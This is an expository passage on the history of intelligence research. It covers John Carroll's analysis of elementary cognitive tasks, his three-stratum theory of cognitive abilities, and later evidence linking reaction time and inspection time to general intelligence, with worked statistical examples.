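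Two visual tests from the kit show what Carroll's analysis adds to factor loadings. In Hidden Patterns, the person marks every drawing that contains a given shape. They know the shape in advance, so they keep it in short-term memory and compare it with parts of each drawing. In Concealed Words, the person writes out a word that is printed with parts of every letter missing. They don't know the word in advance, so they search long-term memory for one that fits the fragments. Although both tests use incomplete or cluttered marks on paper, the kit places Hidden Patterns under "flexibility of closure" and Concealed Words under "speed of closure". French and colleagues had already separated these factors by whether people know what they are looking for. Carroll reinterpreted that distinction as a difference between using short-term and long-term memory.

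Other factors share an operation but differ in the material. Writing synonyms for a given word and writing words that begin with a given letter both require searching long-term memory, but the first search is by meaning and the second by spelling. Looking back at this work in 1986, Carroll wrote that the variety of basic operations had seemed "quite small and finite". The many factors arose from combining a few processes with different kinds of material, senses, memory stores and responses.

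He also had a hypothesis about where factors come from. A factor appears when two or more tasks share a feature on which people differ. An invented example makes the connection with loadings. Two tasks both require people to retrieve a name, and the time this takes varies across people with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. Each task also has a step of its own, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, unrelated to anything else. If the times simply add up, the correlation between the tasks is

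$$r = \frac{40^2}{40^2 + 30^2} = \frac{1600}{2500} = 0.64$$

Two tests produce this result when each loads 0.8 on a common factor, which here is the speed of retrieving names. The formula uses the spread of the retrieval times, not their average.

The example is much simpler than a real test. Most tests in the kit involve several operations, people differ on more than one of them, and those differences may be correlated. Carroll concluded that there are probably no "pure" factors, and that cognitive factors won't fit a rigid grid like the one J. P. Guilford had proposed, in which every ability has its own cell.

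The weak point of Carroll's 1976 analysis is that he identified the operations by examining the tests, without timing anyone. Another analyst might have divided the same test differently. Rose modelled his laboratory tasks as sequences of operations and estimated some of their durations by regression, but he acknowledged how many judgements remained. The researcher still had to propose the operations, decide which measure reflected which operation, and predict that measures sharing an operation would correlate. That prediction is hard to test when a measure involves several operations.

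### What counts as an elementary cognitive task

Carroll needed tasks simple enough for this kind of analysis, so he defined the elementary cognitive task (ECT) in a 1980 monograph, *Individual Difference Relations in Psychometric and Experimental Cognitive Tasks*. The definition has several parts, each of which excludes some tasks.

Carroll described an ECT as one of "a possibly very large number" of tasks, so the term refers to a class of tasks rather than a fixed battery. A person undertakes the task or receives it from somebody else, and therefore has a goal, which rules out idle thought.

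It must also be possible to specify which outcomes are correct. Letter matching meets this condition, unlike a questionnaire about opinions. More than one outcome can be correct, so naming any animal could be an ECT.

The person must be able to reach the outcome through a "relatively small number" of mental processes or operations. Carroll gave no limit, which makes this the loosest part of the definition. Letter matching clearly qualifies and a chess problem clearly does not, but an analogy such as "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" is a borderline case. Carroll's own review included analogies. Roznowski (1987), in *Elementary Cognitive Tasks as Measures of Intelligence*, also included simple reasoning among the tasks researchers were using, along with reaction time, memory span and memory scanning.

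Finally, the correct outcome can depend on the instructions or on the plan that the person adopts. The pair A–a is "same" if the rule concerns names and "different" if it concerns shapes. Identifying an ECT therefore requires knowing both what appears on the screen and what the person is trying to do with it.

To classify such tasks, Carroll broke them down into kinds of process. His writings of 1980 and 1981 distinguish ten.

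| Process | What it does |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keeps the aim of the task in force and guides the other processes |
| Attention | Prepares the person for the kind of stimulus to expect |
| Apprehension | Registers the stimulus in a sensory buffer |
| Perceptual integration | Turns what was registered into a recognisable whole |
| Encoding | Represents the stimulus by the features or meaning that the task requires |
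| Comparison | Determines whether two representations are the same or of the same kind |
| Forming a co-representation | Stores something new in memory and links it to something already there |
| Retrieving a co-representation | Finds in memory something linked to what the person has in mind |
| Transformation | Changes a representation according to a rule |
| Response execution | Produces the answer |

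A shape match in the letter task requires attention, apprehension, perceptual integration, encoding, one comparison and a response, with monitoring throughout. A name match also requires retrieving a co-representation, because the name is stored in memory together with the shape. In memory scanning, the person also forms co-representations while learning the list, then repeats the comparison once for each digit. Mental rotation requires a transformation. Choice reaction mainly involves encoding which light came on and selecting the response that goes with it. Described this way, the three timed tasks share most of their processes, which may be one reason measures from different laboratory tasks correlate.

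### Thurstone's abilities and the simple tasks

Based on Carroll's 1976 analysis, the second column of the table below summarizes the operations involved in each of Thurstone's seven abilities. The last column gives the source of the link between each ability and its simple task. "Inferred" means that the link is based only on a resemblance between the task and Carroll's operations.

| Ability | Main operations and memory stores, after Carroll | Simple task | Origin of the link to the task |
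|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Retrieving word meanings from long-term memory | Letter matching by name | Hunt |
| Word fluency | Searching long-term memory for words by their spelling | Naming words that share a first letter, with each response timed | Inferred |
| Number facility | Retrieving number facts and procedures, and applying them in sequence | Judging whether a simple sum is correct | Inferred |
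| Spatial visualization | Rotating a figure in short-term visual memory, sometimes with further steps | Mental rotation | Inferred |
| Associative memory | Storing pairs in intermediate memory and retrieving them, often with rehearsal | Learning a few pairs and recognising them later | Inferred |
| Perceptual speed | Searching a visual field for a specified item | Finding a target letter, or matching letters by shape | Inferred |
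| Reasoning | Searching memory for a rule or constructing one, then testing it step by step | Simple analogies | Robert Sternberg |

The link between space and mental rotation is close, because the task consists of the operation that Carroll attributed to the ability. The link between verbal comprehension and letter matching, which Hunt studied most, is the most indirect. A vocabulary test depends on which words a person knows. Every adult who can take it already knows the alphabet, so letter matching measures how fast they retrieve the letters' names. Faster retrieval may help people learn more words over the years, but the correlation of −0.30 doesn't show that it does.

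The table has no row for memory scanning or choice reaction time. Both involve comparing or selecting, which nearly every test requires in some form, so there is no reason to assign them to any one primary ability. If they relate to test scores at all, they probably relate weakly to many tests, which makes them more interesting to researchers studying *g* than to those studying Thurstone's list.

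### The review of 1980

The monograph defined ECTs and reviewed what researchers had found with them. Carroll covered 55 studies of individual differences, examined 25 data sets from them, and redid the factor analysis for many of those sets. He later took the same approach to the whole literature on ability tests.

Carroll found promising dimensions of individual difference in basic perceptual processes, reaction and movement times, mental comparison and recognition, the retrieval of names and other responses from semantic memory (general knowledge of words and facts), episodic memory (memory for particular events, such as a list learned a minute ago), and analogical reasoning together with the step-by-step manipulation of symbols. Mental speed therefore did not emerge as a single dimension, and a person could be quick at one family of tasks and ordinary at another.

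Carroll found that people differed in both speed and accuracy on these tasks, and that the two were generally unrelated or only slightly correlated. The measures described earlier are all built from response times, so people who score well on them don't necessarily get more answers right, and some of the variation will come from how much care people decide to take. The finding also fits Lohman's observation that speeded tests and hard tests measure rather different things. However, the tasks were easy for almost everyone, so there were few errors to correlate with speed.

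Carroll found considerable evidence that performance on ECTs was related to scores on ordinary ability tests, but he could seldom say what the relation was. He attributed this mainly to the ability tests, because nobody had adequately identified the components of their scores. When a letter-matching time correlated with a verbal score, for example, the matching time had been fairly well analysed but the verbal score had hardly been analysed at all.

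One component he had in mind was knowledge. At a 1978 conference, he worried that researchers were timing the steps of a procedure and forgetting that people differ in whether they know it (his remarks appear in the volume edited by Snow and colleagues). He admired Robert Sternberg's work on analogies, which divided a solution into stages and timed each one, but Sternberg's subjects were Yale undergraduates who already knew what an analogy was.

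Carroll contrasted them with a 37-year-old villager who could not read, whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had interviewed in the early 1930s. Luria told him that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow in England. The man said he didn't know, because he had only been in the Kashgar country. When Luria pressed him to go by what he had just heard, he talked about what kinds of soil suit cotton. He was not trying to deduce a conclusion from the premises, so Carroll thought it would be meaningless to analyse his answers into Sternberg's stages. Timing the stages measures differences among people who use the same method. For everyone else, an ordinary reasoning test may be measuring which method they use.

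Carroll still thought ECTs were worth studying, and researchers later followed his suggestion by examining their correlation with *g*. He was not optimistic that ECTs could replace ordinary tests in schools or in selecting people for jobs, and thought they mattered more for the theory of cognitive ability than for practical testing. Hunt's figures support his doubts. A battery with a multiple correlation of 0.6 leaves 64 per cent of the variance in a verbal test unexplained and requires a laboratory and hundreds of timed trials, while the verbal test needs only paper and a pencil.

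## The three-stratum theory, 1987 to 1993

Carroll's 1980 review had shown how little anyone knew about what goes into an ordinary ability test. In 1981 he began a survey of the research on those tests that took him about ten years. His bibliography grew to nearly ten thousand items, including more than 2,500 studies that used factor analysis to investigate cognitive abilities.

Carroll gave an interim account in 1987 and the finished theory in 1993. The two differ a good deal, mainly in how many narrow abilities he thought there were.

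### The data sets and why Carroll reanalysed them

Carroll (1993), in *Human cognitive abilities*, reanalysed more than 460 data sets, so he must have left out most of the studies he had found. A reanalysis needs the original correlation table, which rules out studies that published only their factors. It also needs enough tests to separate one factor from another. Many older studies had too few tests to estimate *g* well, so the evidence for the top of the hierarchy comes from only part of the collection.

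*Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review written from an African perspective, gives the publication dates of Carroll's datasets as 1925 to 1987 and lists nineteen countries of origin, counting England and Scotland separately. Most are in Europe or the English-speaking world, and South Africa is the only African country. Factor analysts also tended to test people they could easily assemble for several hours, such as pupils, students and military recruits. The theory therefore mainly describes differences among people with some schooling and provides little information about people like the villager whom Luria questioned about cotton.

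In a chapter of *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (1987), edited by Ronning, Glover and colleagues, Carroll explained that he expected more consistent and interpretable results if he analysed all the correlations in the same way by current methods. Listing the published factors and counting how often each one appeared could have saved him years, but the counts would have depended partly on which rotation methods the studies used. Thurstone's 1934 battery, for example, had yielded nine named abilities under one rotation and a large general factor under another.

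Some published factors were also wrong. In 1941 J. P. Guilford analysed a test in which people hear two tones and judge whether the second is higher or lower. The difference in pitch ranges from about a semitone to almost nothing. Guilford concluded that the test measured three separate abilities, but Carroll showed in 1983 that this result came from statistical artefacts and that the test measures essentially one ability.

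Differences in difficulty can create extra factors of this kind. Suppose that a set of pass-or-fail items measures one ability perfectly, so everyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones. If 90 per cent of people pass one item and 10 per cent pass another, then 10 per cent pass both, and the correlation between the items is

$$r = \frac{0.10 - (0.90 \times 0.10)}{\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}} = \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.11$$

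Two items that 90 per cent of people pass would have a correlation of 1. The easy items therefore cluster together, as do the hard ones, and an analyst who interprets the correlations without allowing for difficulty will find an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor where there is only one ability.

Using one procedure throughout makes the results comparable, but any bias in the procedure affects every data set. Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018) later argued in *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* that Carroll probably extracted too many broad factors. The data sets were also less independent than their number suggests. Researchers had been borrowing each other's tests for decades, partly through kits like the one Carroll had helped to assemble, so a factor could recur because the data sets shared tests.

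### From correlations to strata

Carroll opened his methodology chapter, *Survey and Analysis of Correlational and Factor-Analytic Research on Cognitive Abilities*, with Thurstone's remark that factorial methods were "still imperfect". In four steps, he extracted factors, rotated them, factored the correlations among them and divided each test's variance among the levels. The six-test battery from the earlier sections, with two verbal, two spatial and two numerical tests, illustrates each step.

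A common method of extraction makes the first factor account for as much of the common variance as possible, then makes each later factor account for as much as possible of what remains. In the six-test battery, every test loads 0.65 on the first factor, and two smaller factors contrast one kind of test with another. The first factor accounts for 67 per cent of the common variance. It closely resembles *g* but is too large, because it includes some of the variance that only tests of the same kind share.

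Rotation then moves the factors towards simple structure and lets them correlate, which recovers the familiar loadings of 0.8 and correlations of 0.5.

Factoring those correlations gives the single second-order factor, with loadings of 0.71. A large and varied battery can yield several second-order factors, and the analyst can then factor their correlations to reach a third order.

So far the tests have loadings only on the lowest factors. John Schmid and John Leiman had published a way to finish the job in 1957. Their transformation gives every test a loading on the factors at every level and makes all the factors uncorrelated. It extends the calculation that Thurstone had used to split a primary ability into a general part and a remainder. If a test loads *λ* on a narrow factor, the narrow factor loads *γ* on a broad one, and the broad factor loads *β* on *g*, then the test's new loadings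 are

$$g:\ \lambda\gamma\beta \qquad \text{broad}:\ \lambda\gamma\sqrt{1-\beta^2} \qquad \text{narrow}:\ \lambda\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$$

The squares of the three loadings add up to *λ*², so the transformation divides up the test's common variance without changing the total.

The six-test battery has two levels, so vocabulary's loading of 0.8 becomes 0.57 on *g* and 0.57 on the verbal factor. *g* accounts for half of the common variance, whereas the first extracted factor accounted for 67 per cent.

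An invented test with three levels above it, where *λ*, *γ* and *β* are all 0.8, shows how the shares can fall in a taller hierarchy.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Loading | Share of the test's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Broad factor | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Narrow factor | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Unique to the test | | | 36% |

The broad factor explains the smallest share of the variance because, after the transformation, it covers only what its narrow factors have in common beyond *g*. A broad ability can therefore seem important because it groups several tests, yet explain little of the variance in any one of them.

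These shares also affect what a total score measures. If the scores on the two verbal tests in the six-test battery are added, the variance of the total is 39 per cent *g*, 39 per cent verbal and 22 per cent unique. Adding the second test reduces the unique share, but *g* and verbal ability still contribute equally. Adding all six tests raises the share of *g* to 66 per cent, because *g* is the only factor common to all of them. It is therefore easier to measure *g* fairly purely with a varied battery than to measure verbal ability fairly purely with any number of verbal tests.

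In a passage that Beaujean quotes in *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence*, Carroll called the transformation "to a degree" a straitjacket. It derives the upper factors from the correlations among the lower ones, so a test can relate to a broad factor only through the narrow factors below it. He thought that factors might differ in how widely they apply, without the wider ones containing the narrower.

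In 1996 Carroll gave an example with a pattern of loadings that the transformation would not normally produce. His imaginary test loads 0.6 on *g*, 0.5 on fluid intelligence, 0.4 on a narrow verbal factor and 0.3 on a narrow induction factor. Induction belongs under fluid intelligence, but the verbal factor belongs under crystallized intelligence, on which the test has no loading. Carroll assumed that the four factors influenced the test independently. Their squared loadings add up to 0.86, which leaves 14 per cent of the variance unique.

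### Orders and strata

A factor's order is the number of rounds of factoring needed to reach it. That number depends on which tests are in the battery, so Carroll needed another word for how general an ability is. According to McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, he called this the ability's stratum and credited Cattell with the distinction between order and stratum.

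A 2003 analysis by Carroll and McGrew shows how a factor's order can differ from its stratum. It covered 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 and produced nine first-order factors with *g* directly above them. This made *g* a second-order factor, but it still belonged to stratum III. Most of the first-order factors were broad abilities, which belong to stratum II. If the analysis had included several tests of each narrow ability, the first-order factors could have been narrow instead.

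The computer can therefore calculate a factor's order, but only the analyst can assign its stratum, by looking at the tests and judging how wide a range of tasks they cover. Matching up more than 460 data sets this way took a great deal of judgement. Carroll knew both the tests and the theories exceptionally well, and McGrew admiringly describes his factor analysis as a blend of art and science. Because the results depended partly on Carroll's judgement, another expert with the same computer output might have arrived at a slightly different hierarchy.

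### The interim count of 1987

When Carroll started, he expected to find fewer factors than the 120 in Guilford's model but a few more than earlier reviewers had listed. By 1987 he thought there were no more than about thirty distinct factors of cognitive ability, compared with the 59 French had listed in 1951. He thought many of the thirty were specific and of little importance.

Thurstone and other early investigators had already identified most of the factors that kept recurring. Carroll was confident of induction, deductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial relations, visualization, closure, perceptual speed, associative memory, word fluency and memory span. Number, one of Thurstone's seven factors, is missing, but Carroll did not present the list as complete.

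The two spatial factors improve on the single space factor in Thurstone's original study. Spatial relations covers quick judgements about simple figures, as in Flags. Visualization covers harder problems in which people mentally move or fold parts of a figure, as in Punched Holes. With both factors, the tests that Thurstone had struggled to place are easier to classify.

Carroll saw fairly solid evidence for seven broad factors above the narrow ones: fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, visual perception, auditory perception, speed, memory capacity and idea production. Some of these seemed to correlate too, which suggested to him that Spearman had been right about *g*.

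Carroll also found that, on average, about half of a test's common variance came from its primary factor and the rest from higher-order factors. The six-test battery happens to match this figure exactly. The finding fully supports neither Thurstone nor Spearman. With that split, a vocabulary score reflects both verbal ability and higher-order factors that also affect quite different tests, so treating it as a measure of only verbal ability or only *g* overlooks half of its common variance. Because the figure is an average over very different tests, it may not hold for any particular one.

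### The finished hierarchy

By 1993 the theory had eight broad abilities. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, counts more than 70 narrow ones below them. The table lists the broad abilities by their loading on *g*, from highest to lowest, with a selection of the narrow abilities.

| Stratum II: broad ability | What its tests require | Stratum I: some narrow abilities |
|---|---|---|
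| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning with unfamiliar material | Induction, deductive (sequential) reasoning, quantitative reasoning |
| Crystallized intelligence | Language and knowledge acquired through learning | Verbal comprehension, vocabulary knowledge, reading comprehension |
| General memory and learning | Storing new material and recalling it soon afterwards | Memory span, associative memory, free recall |
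| Broad visual perception | Recognising, imagining and transforming shapes | Visualization, spatial relations, speed of closure |
| Broad auditory perception | Telling sounds apart and following patterns in them | Discrimination of speech sounds, discrimination of pitch, judgement of rhythm |
| Broad retrieval ability | Producing words and ideas from memory | Ideational fluency, word fluency, originality |
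| Broad cognitive speediness | Working quickly through easy test items | Number facility, perceptual speed, rate of test taking |
| Processing speed | Responding quickly to a single stimulus | Simple reaction time, choice reaction time, speed of mental comparison |

*g* stands alone at stratum III.

All seven of Thurstone's primary abilities appear at stratum I, spread over six of the eight broad abilities. Carroll grouped number facility with the speed abilities rather than with reasoning. Thurstone's number tests were mostly quick sums, and people who do those fast are not necessarily good at working out a mathematical relation, which Carroll placed under fluid intelligence.

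The table also shows what changed after 1987. The single broad speed factor became two, one for working through easy tests and another for reaction times. The number of narrow abilities more than doubled and passed French's 59, so Carroll's original guess was better than his interim one. But he may not have been equally sure of every ability on the longer list. Definitions of the narrow abilities from Sacramento State, written for the later CHC theory, describe memory span precisely, as recalling a series in the right order after hearing or seeing it once. According to the same source, existing research does not clearly define imagery or learning abilities.

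Little of the overall design was new. The British psychologist Philip Vernon had already put *g* above a verbal-educational factor and a practical-spatial one, with minor factors such as number below those. Carroll's list of broad abilities looks much like Cattell and Horn's, and he wrote that their theory seemed to offer "the most well-founded and reasonable approach" to the structure of abilities, though he disagreed with Horn about *g*. Carroll was the first to fit the abilities into one scheme after analyzing so much of the evidence in the same way.

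Horn still admired the result and compared it to Mendeleev's periodic table. The comparison is apt for the amount of scattered material that Carroll brought together, but Mendeleev could also predict unknown elements from the gaps in his table. Carroll's hierarchy doesn't allow similar predictions of unknown abilities, because nothing in it determines how many narrow abilities a broad one should have. Guilford's grid, which Carroll had rejected, did allow such predictions.

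### Level and speed

Carroll distinguished speed from level, which is how difficult a task a person can manage. On fifty easy additions, which measure speed, two people may both get every answer right while one finishes in half the time. On a set of increasingly hard number series, which measures level, one of them may solve twelve and the other twenty, and another hour would not help either of them.

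Carroll sorted abilities by this distinction as well as by stratum. For a level factor, one can rank the tasks by difficulty and see how far each person gets. For a speed factor, almost everyone can do the tasks, and people differ in how fast they do them. He suggested that this might be the broadest way of classifying cognitive tasks.

Cognitive speediness and processing speed consist of speed abilities, but other broad abilities include both level and speed abilities. In visual perception, for example, visualization is a level ability, while spatial relations depends largely on speed. Retrieval ability consists mainly of fluency abilities, which researchers measure by counting the words or ideas people produce in a fixed time.

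In Carroll's ordering, the two broad speed abilities lie farthest from *g*, which fits Lohman's finding that hard tests have more in common with one another than quick ones do. But many of the data sets came from group tests with time limits. If someone answers 25 of 40 items before time runs out, the score alone doesn't show whether the other items were too hard or the person was too slow. So some of the factors Carroll classified as level abilities probably contain a fair amount of speed.

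Speed also complicated Carroll's attempt, in the 1987 chapter, to define every ability by how a person's chance of success falls as tasks get harder. Comparing two simple shapes has no obvious scale of difficulty, so he proposed using a person's speed on repeated trials instead.

### What Carroll claimed and what he left open

Carroll thought the factors described real and stable differences in what people can do and were not just products of the mathematics. He suspected that they reflected physiological differences, such as how fast nerve cells fire, but no reanalysis of the survey's correlations among test scores could have confirmed this.

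Carroll was more careful about *g* than his reputation suggests. In a 1997 definition that Beaujean quotes, a general factor has to load on all or nearly all possible tests of cognitive ability. Carroll also wanted it to be a "true ability", not just a measure of associations among narrower abilities that might come from "the effects of common learnings".

Schools could produce such associations. If some schools teach both reading and arithmetic better than others do, the two skills will correlate among pupils, and a second-order factor will appear even if no single property of the pupils' minds causes it. Thurstone had made the same point geometrically, using trapezoids.

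The 1993 survey can't show that *g* exists independently of the lower factors, because Carroll's procedure calculates *g* from the correlations among them. McGrew collects several of Carroll's later statements to this effect. In one, Carroll asked whether *g* was "merely a mathematical artifact", and in another he wrote that nobody had adequately shown it to be a true ability. He was still confident that a general factor would turn up, though much less sure what it was. He kept finding a large one in new data and went on arguing against Horn, who regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction.

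His position on the number of strata was similar. Three levels were enough for the data he had, but he allowed for intermediate ones, and he said he could picture a structure in which all the factors were uncorrelated and differed "only in their degree of generality". If generality is a matter of degree, the boundaries between narrow, broad and general factors are partly a matter of convenience. Visual perception covers a wider range of tasks than visualization, which covers a wider range than mental paper folding. An investigator who gave people ten paper-folding tests might well find a factor narrower than anything in stratum I.

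### Elementary tasks in the hierarchy

The strata rank abilities by how many kinds of test they affect, not by how complicated the thinking is. Reading comprehension, for example, is a narrow ability that calls for complicated thinking. The bottom stratum is therefore not made up of elementary cognitive tasks, which are tasks people can do with only a few mental operations, and the broader abilities are not built out of such tasks.

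The simple tasks of the 1970s are spread across the hierarchy. Choice reaction time has its own narrow factor under processing speed, and letter matching and memory scanning fit best under another processing speed factor, speed of mental comparison. Mental rotation belongs with spatial relations under visual perception. Learning pairs of words belongs under memory, and simple analogies come closest to fluid intelligence.

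The theory places reaction-time tasks farthest from *g*, which is consistent with Hunt's "0.3 barrier". If a reaction-time measure had a hypothetical loading of 0.4 on *g*, a reasoning test had one of 0.7, and they shared nothing else, they would correlate at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The theory can reproduce a correlation of that size, but it doesn't explain why the reaction-time loading should be 0.4 rather than 0.1 or 0.8.

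Some of the tasks have no settled place. People use different methods to check a sentence against a picture, so that task could belong with verbal comprehension for some people and with spatial ability for others. Carroll mentioned this complication in the 1987 volume and put it aside until researchers had dealt with simpler cases.

A factor for speed of mental comparison summarises how people's memory-scanning times vary together with their times on other tasks. It does not explain the finding that had made memory scanning interesting, which is that the time rises by a constant amount with each extra digit.

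The same goes for most of the ten processes in Carroll's own list. Monitoring and encoding, for example, are involved in nearly every test, but neither has its own factor in the finished theory. They may contribute to *g*, people may differ too little in them to affect the correlations, or their effects may be spread over many factors. The survey provides no way to tell which of these explanations is right. Carroll thought factor analysis was most useful for telling processes apart. He took a lack of correlation between two measures as a sign that they depended on different processes, but he was much slower to conclude from a correlation that the processes were the same.

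## Evidence on elementary tasks and general ability since the 1980s

Carroll's hierarchy put reaction times farther from *g* than any other broad ability, but Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought they could help explain *g*. According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, he proposed that people who encode and retrieve information quickly do better on many kinds of demanding tests, which makes the scores correlate. *Binet's Error* compares people, on this view, to computers that run the same program on processors of different speeds.

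Deary (1996), in *Reductionism and intelligence*, set out the requirements for explaining differences in intelligence through the processes that elementary tasks measure. The task must measure a process that researchers have established independently, and it must correlate with test scores above Hunt's 0.3 barrier, preferably above 0.4. Differences on the task must also help cause later differences in intelligence, not just result from them, and researchers must explain how. Research since the 1980s has found many correlations but has done much less to meet the other requirements.

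### Choice reaction times

Jensen measured choice reaction times with a sloping console that had eight lights and buttons in a semicircle above the home key. He varied the number of lights in use from one to eight to find the slope and intercept of each person's Hick line. Researchers were interested in the slope because, if it measures how fast a person gains information, it should correlate with intelligence, while the intercept, which mostly reflects the time taken to see the light and move a finger, should not.

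That prediction failed. According to Deary, average decision time, average movement time and the variability of a person's times all correlated with test scores at least as strongly as the slope did, and the correlations rarely exceeded 0.2 to 0.3. Slopes, like difference scores, tend to be unreliable, which may explain part of the failure. Averages are more reliable, but they combine everything a person does between the light coming on and the button press, so their correlations with *g* are harder to interpret.

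*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The mean correlation between speed measures and intelligence was −0.24, so faster people tended to score slightly higher. For reaction times, the mean correlation ranged from −0.22 with one possible signal to −0.40 with eight.

Many of those studies tested students, who differ less in ability than the general population does. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, used a sample of 2,196 people from in and around Glasgow. Participants pressed a single button when a zero appeared in 20 trials, and pressed whichever of four buttons matched a digit in another 40. Their reaction times correlated with their scores on a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning as follows.

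| Age | Simple reaction time | Four-choice reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

The four-choice task meets both of Deary's thresholds. Its correlation with test scores was stronger in the pooled sample (−0.58) than in any of the three age groups, because older people were slower and scored lower. Studies that mix ages can therefore exaggerate the link. For simple reaction time, the relationship was steeper among people with low scores, which fits Hunt's suggestion about very slow basic processes.

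The reasoning test had 65 items, so its time limit probably rewarded speed too. According to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a time limit makes reasoning scores depend more on mental speed, and timed tests correlate better with other timed measures. But mental speed also correlates substantially with scores on reasoning tests without time limits, according to the same review, so the limits can't be the whole explanation.

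### Inspection time

The inspection time task does not require a quick response. Two vertical lines, one much longer than the other, appear briefly before a masking pattern replaces them, and the person takes as long as they like to say which was longer. Nobody makes mistakes with unlimited viewing, so the experimenter varies the exposure to find how long each person needs to see the lines to reach a set accuracy, often between 75 and 90 per cent.

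Douglas Vickers and his colleagues devised the inspection time task around 1970. They assumed that vision takes in information in brief snapshots and adds it to one of two counters, one for each answer, until one of them reaches a threshold. A person's inspection time would then reflect a basic limit on how fast they can take in information.

The first studies of inspection time found correlations with IQ between −0.8 and −0.9, but the samples were small and included people with intellectual disabilities. In 1987 Ted Nettelbeck, who had run those studies with Lally, averaged sixteen studies of young adults without such disabilities and got −0.35. Grudnik and Kranzler's 2001 meta-analysis, which covered more than 4,100 people, found an average correlation of −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for artefacts such as unreliable measurement and samples with too narrow a range of ability. The corrected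 figure is an estimate for ideal conditions, so it isn't comparable with the raw reaction-time correlations.

Eyesight does not explain the result, since the corrected correlation was −0.58 for versions of the task that use sounds and −0.49 for visual ones. Practice is a more serious problem, because Bors, Stokes and colleagues (1999), in *Inspection Time and Intelligence*, found that people improved when they repeated the task, and that the correlation with IQ weakened as they did. If the task measured a fixed limit on the intake of information, practice should not improve performance so easily. Practice doesn't remove every such correlation, however. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026), a factor based on five quick decision tasks correlated with all the other ability factors on both a first and a second attempt.

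Strategies do not seem to create the correlation between inspection time and intelligence. Some participants notice that one line seems to move when the mask appears, and more intelligent people may be more likely to find this trick. But in Grudnik and Kranzler's analysis, the corrected correlation was stronger among people who used no such strategy (−0.77) than among those who did (−0.60), so strategies seem to obscure the relationship.

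Attention and motivation are harder to rule out. Bors and colleagues measured inattention by errors at the longest exposures, where anyone who is watching should succeed. Inattention accounted for part of the correlation with IQ, but their last experiment suggested that other processes, perhaps including mental speed, also contributed. A general willingness to try hard does not explain why four-choice reaction times in the Glasgow study predicted test scores so much better than simple reaction times from the same people. However, the four-choice task may reward sustained effort more, so motivation could still play a limited role.

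By 2001, Nettelbeck had concluded in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities* that the inspection time task measures low-level functions that contribute to intelligence, but not the speed of any single mechanism. By Deary's criteria, inspection time correlates respectably with psychometric abilities but has no validated process behind it.

### What several tasks have in common

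One elementary task predicts *g* poorly partly because most of the variation in its times has nothing to do with other tasks. Suppose that every task loads 0.5 on a common speed factor, and that this factor correlates 0.6 with *g* (ignoring the minus signs). If nothing else connects them, a single task correlates with *g* at

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$$

which is Hunt's barrier. Averaging several tasks cancels some of what is peculiar to each. The average of ten such tasks correlates 0.53 with *g*, and adding more brings the figure closer to 0.6 but never past it. The ceiling depends on how strongly the shared factor is related to *g*, so a bigger battery can't do the work of a better theory.

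In *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*, Goecke, Schmitz and Wilhelm (2021) reviewed evidence that mental speed has a general factor and several factors for particular kinds of task, and that only the general factor predicts reasoning or working memory.

The same work casts doubt on one detail of Carroll's hierarchy, the separation of speed on easy written tests from reaction time. Goecke and colleagues think a similar division in later theories largely reflects how researchers measure the two. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* attributes it to test mode alone.

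### Kranzler and Jensen against Carroll

A factor that several tasks share could still be one process or a mixture of many. John Kranzler and Jensen tested this in "The nature of psychometric *g*: Unitary process or a number of independent processes?" (1991). They gave people elementary tasks and conventional ability tests, extracted *g* from the ability tests, and converted the elementary-task measures into uncorrelated components. They reasoned that if *g* is a single process, only one component should predict it. More than one did, and they concluded that differences in *g* come from several independent sources.

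Carroll replied in the same journal under the title "No demonstration that *g* is not unitary". The statistical point is easiest to see in an invented example where the truth is known. Suppose that *g* really is one thing. One elementary task loads 0.6 on it, another loads 0.2, and they share nothing else, so they correlate 0.12. An analyst who extracts components from these two tasks gets their sum and their difference, which do not correlate with each other. Their correlations with *g* are

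$$\text{sum: } \frac{0.6+0.2}{\sqrt{2(1+0.12)}} \approx 0.53 \qquad \text{difference: } \frac{0.6-0.2}{\sqrt{2(1-0.12)}} \approx 0.30$$

The two uncorrelated components both predict the same *g*. The difference between the two tasks predicts it because the first task depends on *g* more than the second does. The components are uncorrelated because of how they are calculated, and they need not correspond to separate mental processes.

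The same numbers would also result if the two components were real, independent processes and *g* were a weighted sum of them and other things. So the example supports Carroll's objection but does not prove that *g* is unitary. *Evaluation of multidimensional models of WAIS IV subtest performance* says he asserted that *g* is unitary, but the title of his reply makes a weaker and safer claim.

Kranzler and Jensen published one more paper, asking whether unitary *g* was an "unquestioned postulate or empirical fact", and Carroll published one in reply, saying there was "still no demonstration" that *g* was not unitary.

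Better evidence would have to come from comparing each elementary task's correlations with different ability tests. In the example, if *g* is the only connection, the first task should correlate three times as strongly as the second with every ability test. If *g* is a mixture and ability tests draw on its components in different proportions, the ratio should vary from test to test. This check is not conclusive, because a verbal task and a verbal test may share something besides *g*, which would also change the ratio, and a mixture whose components always came in the same proportions would look like a single process.

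### Separating efficiency from caution

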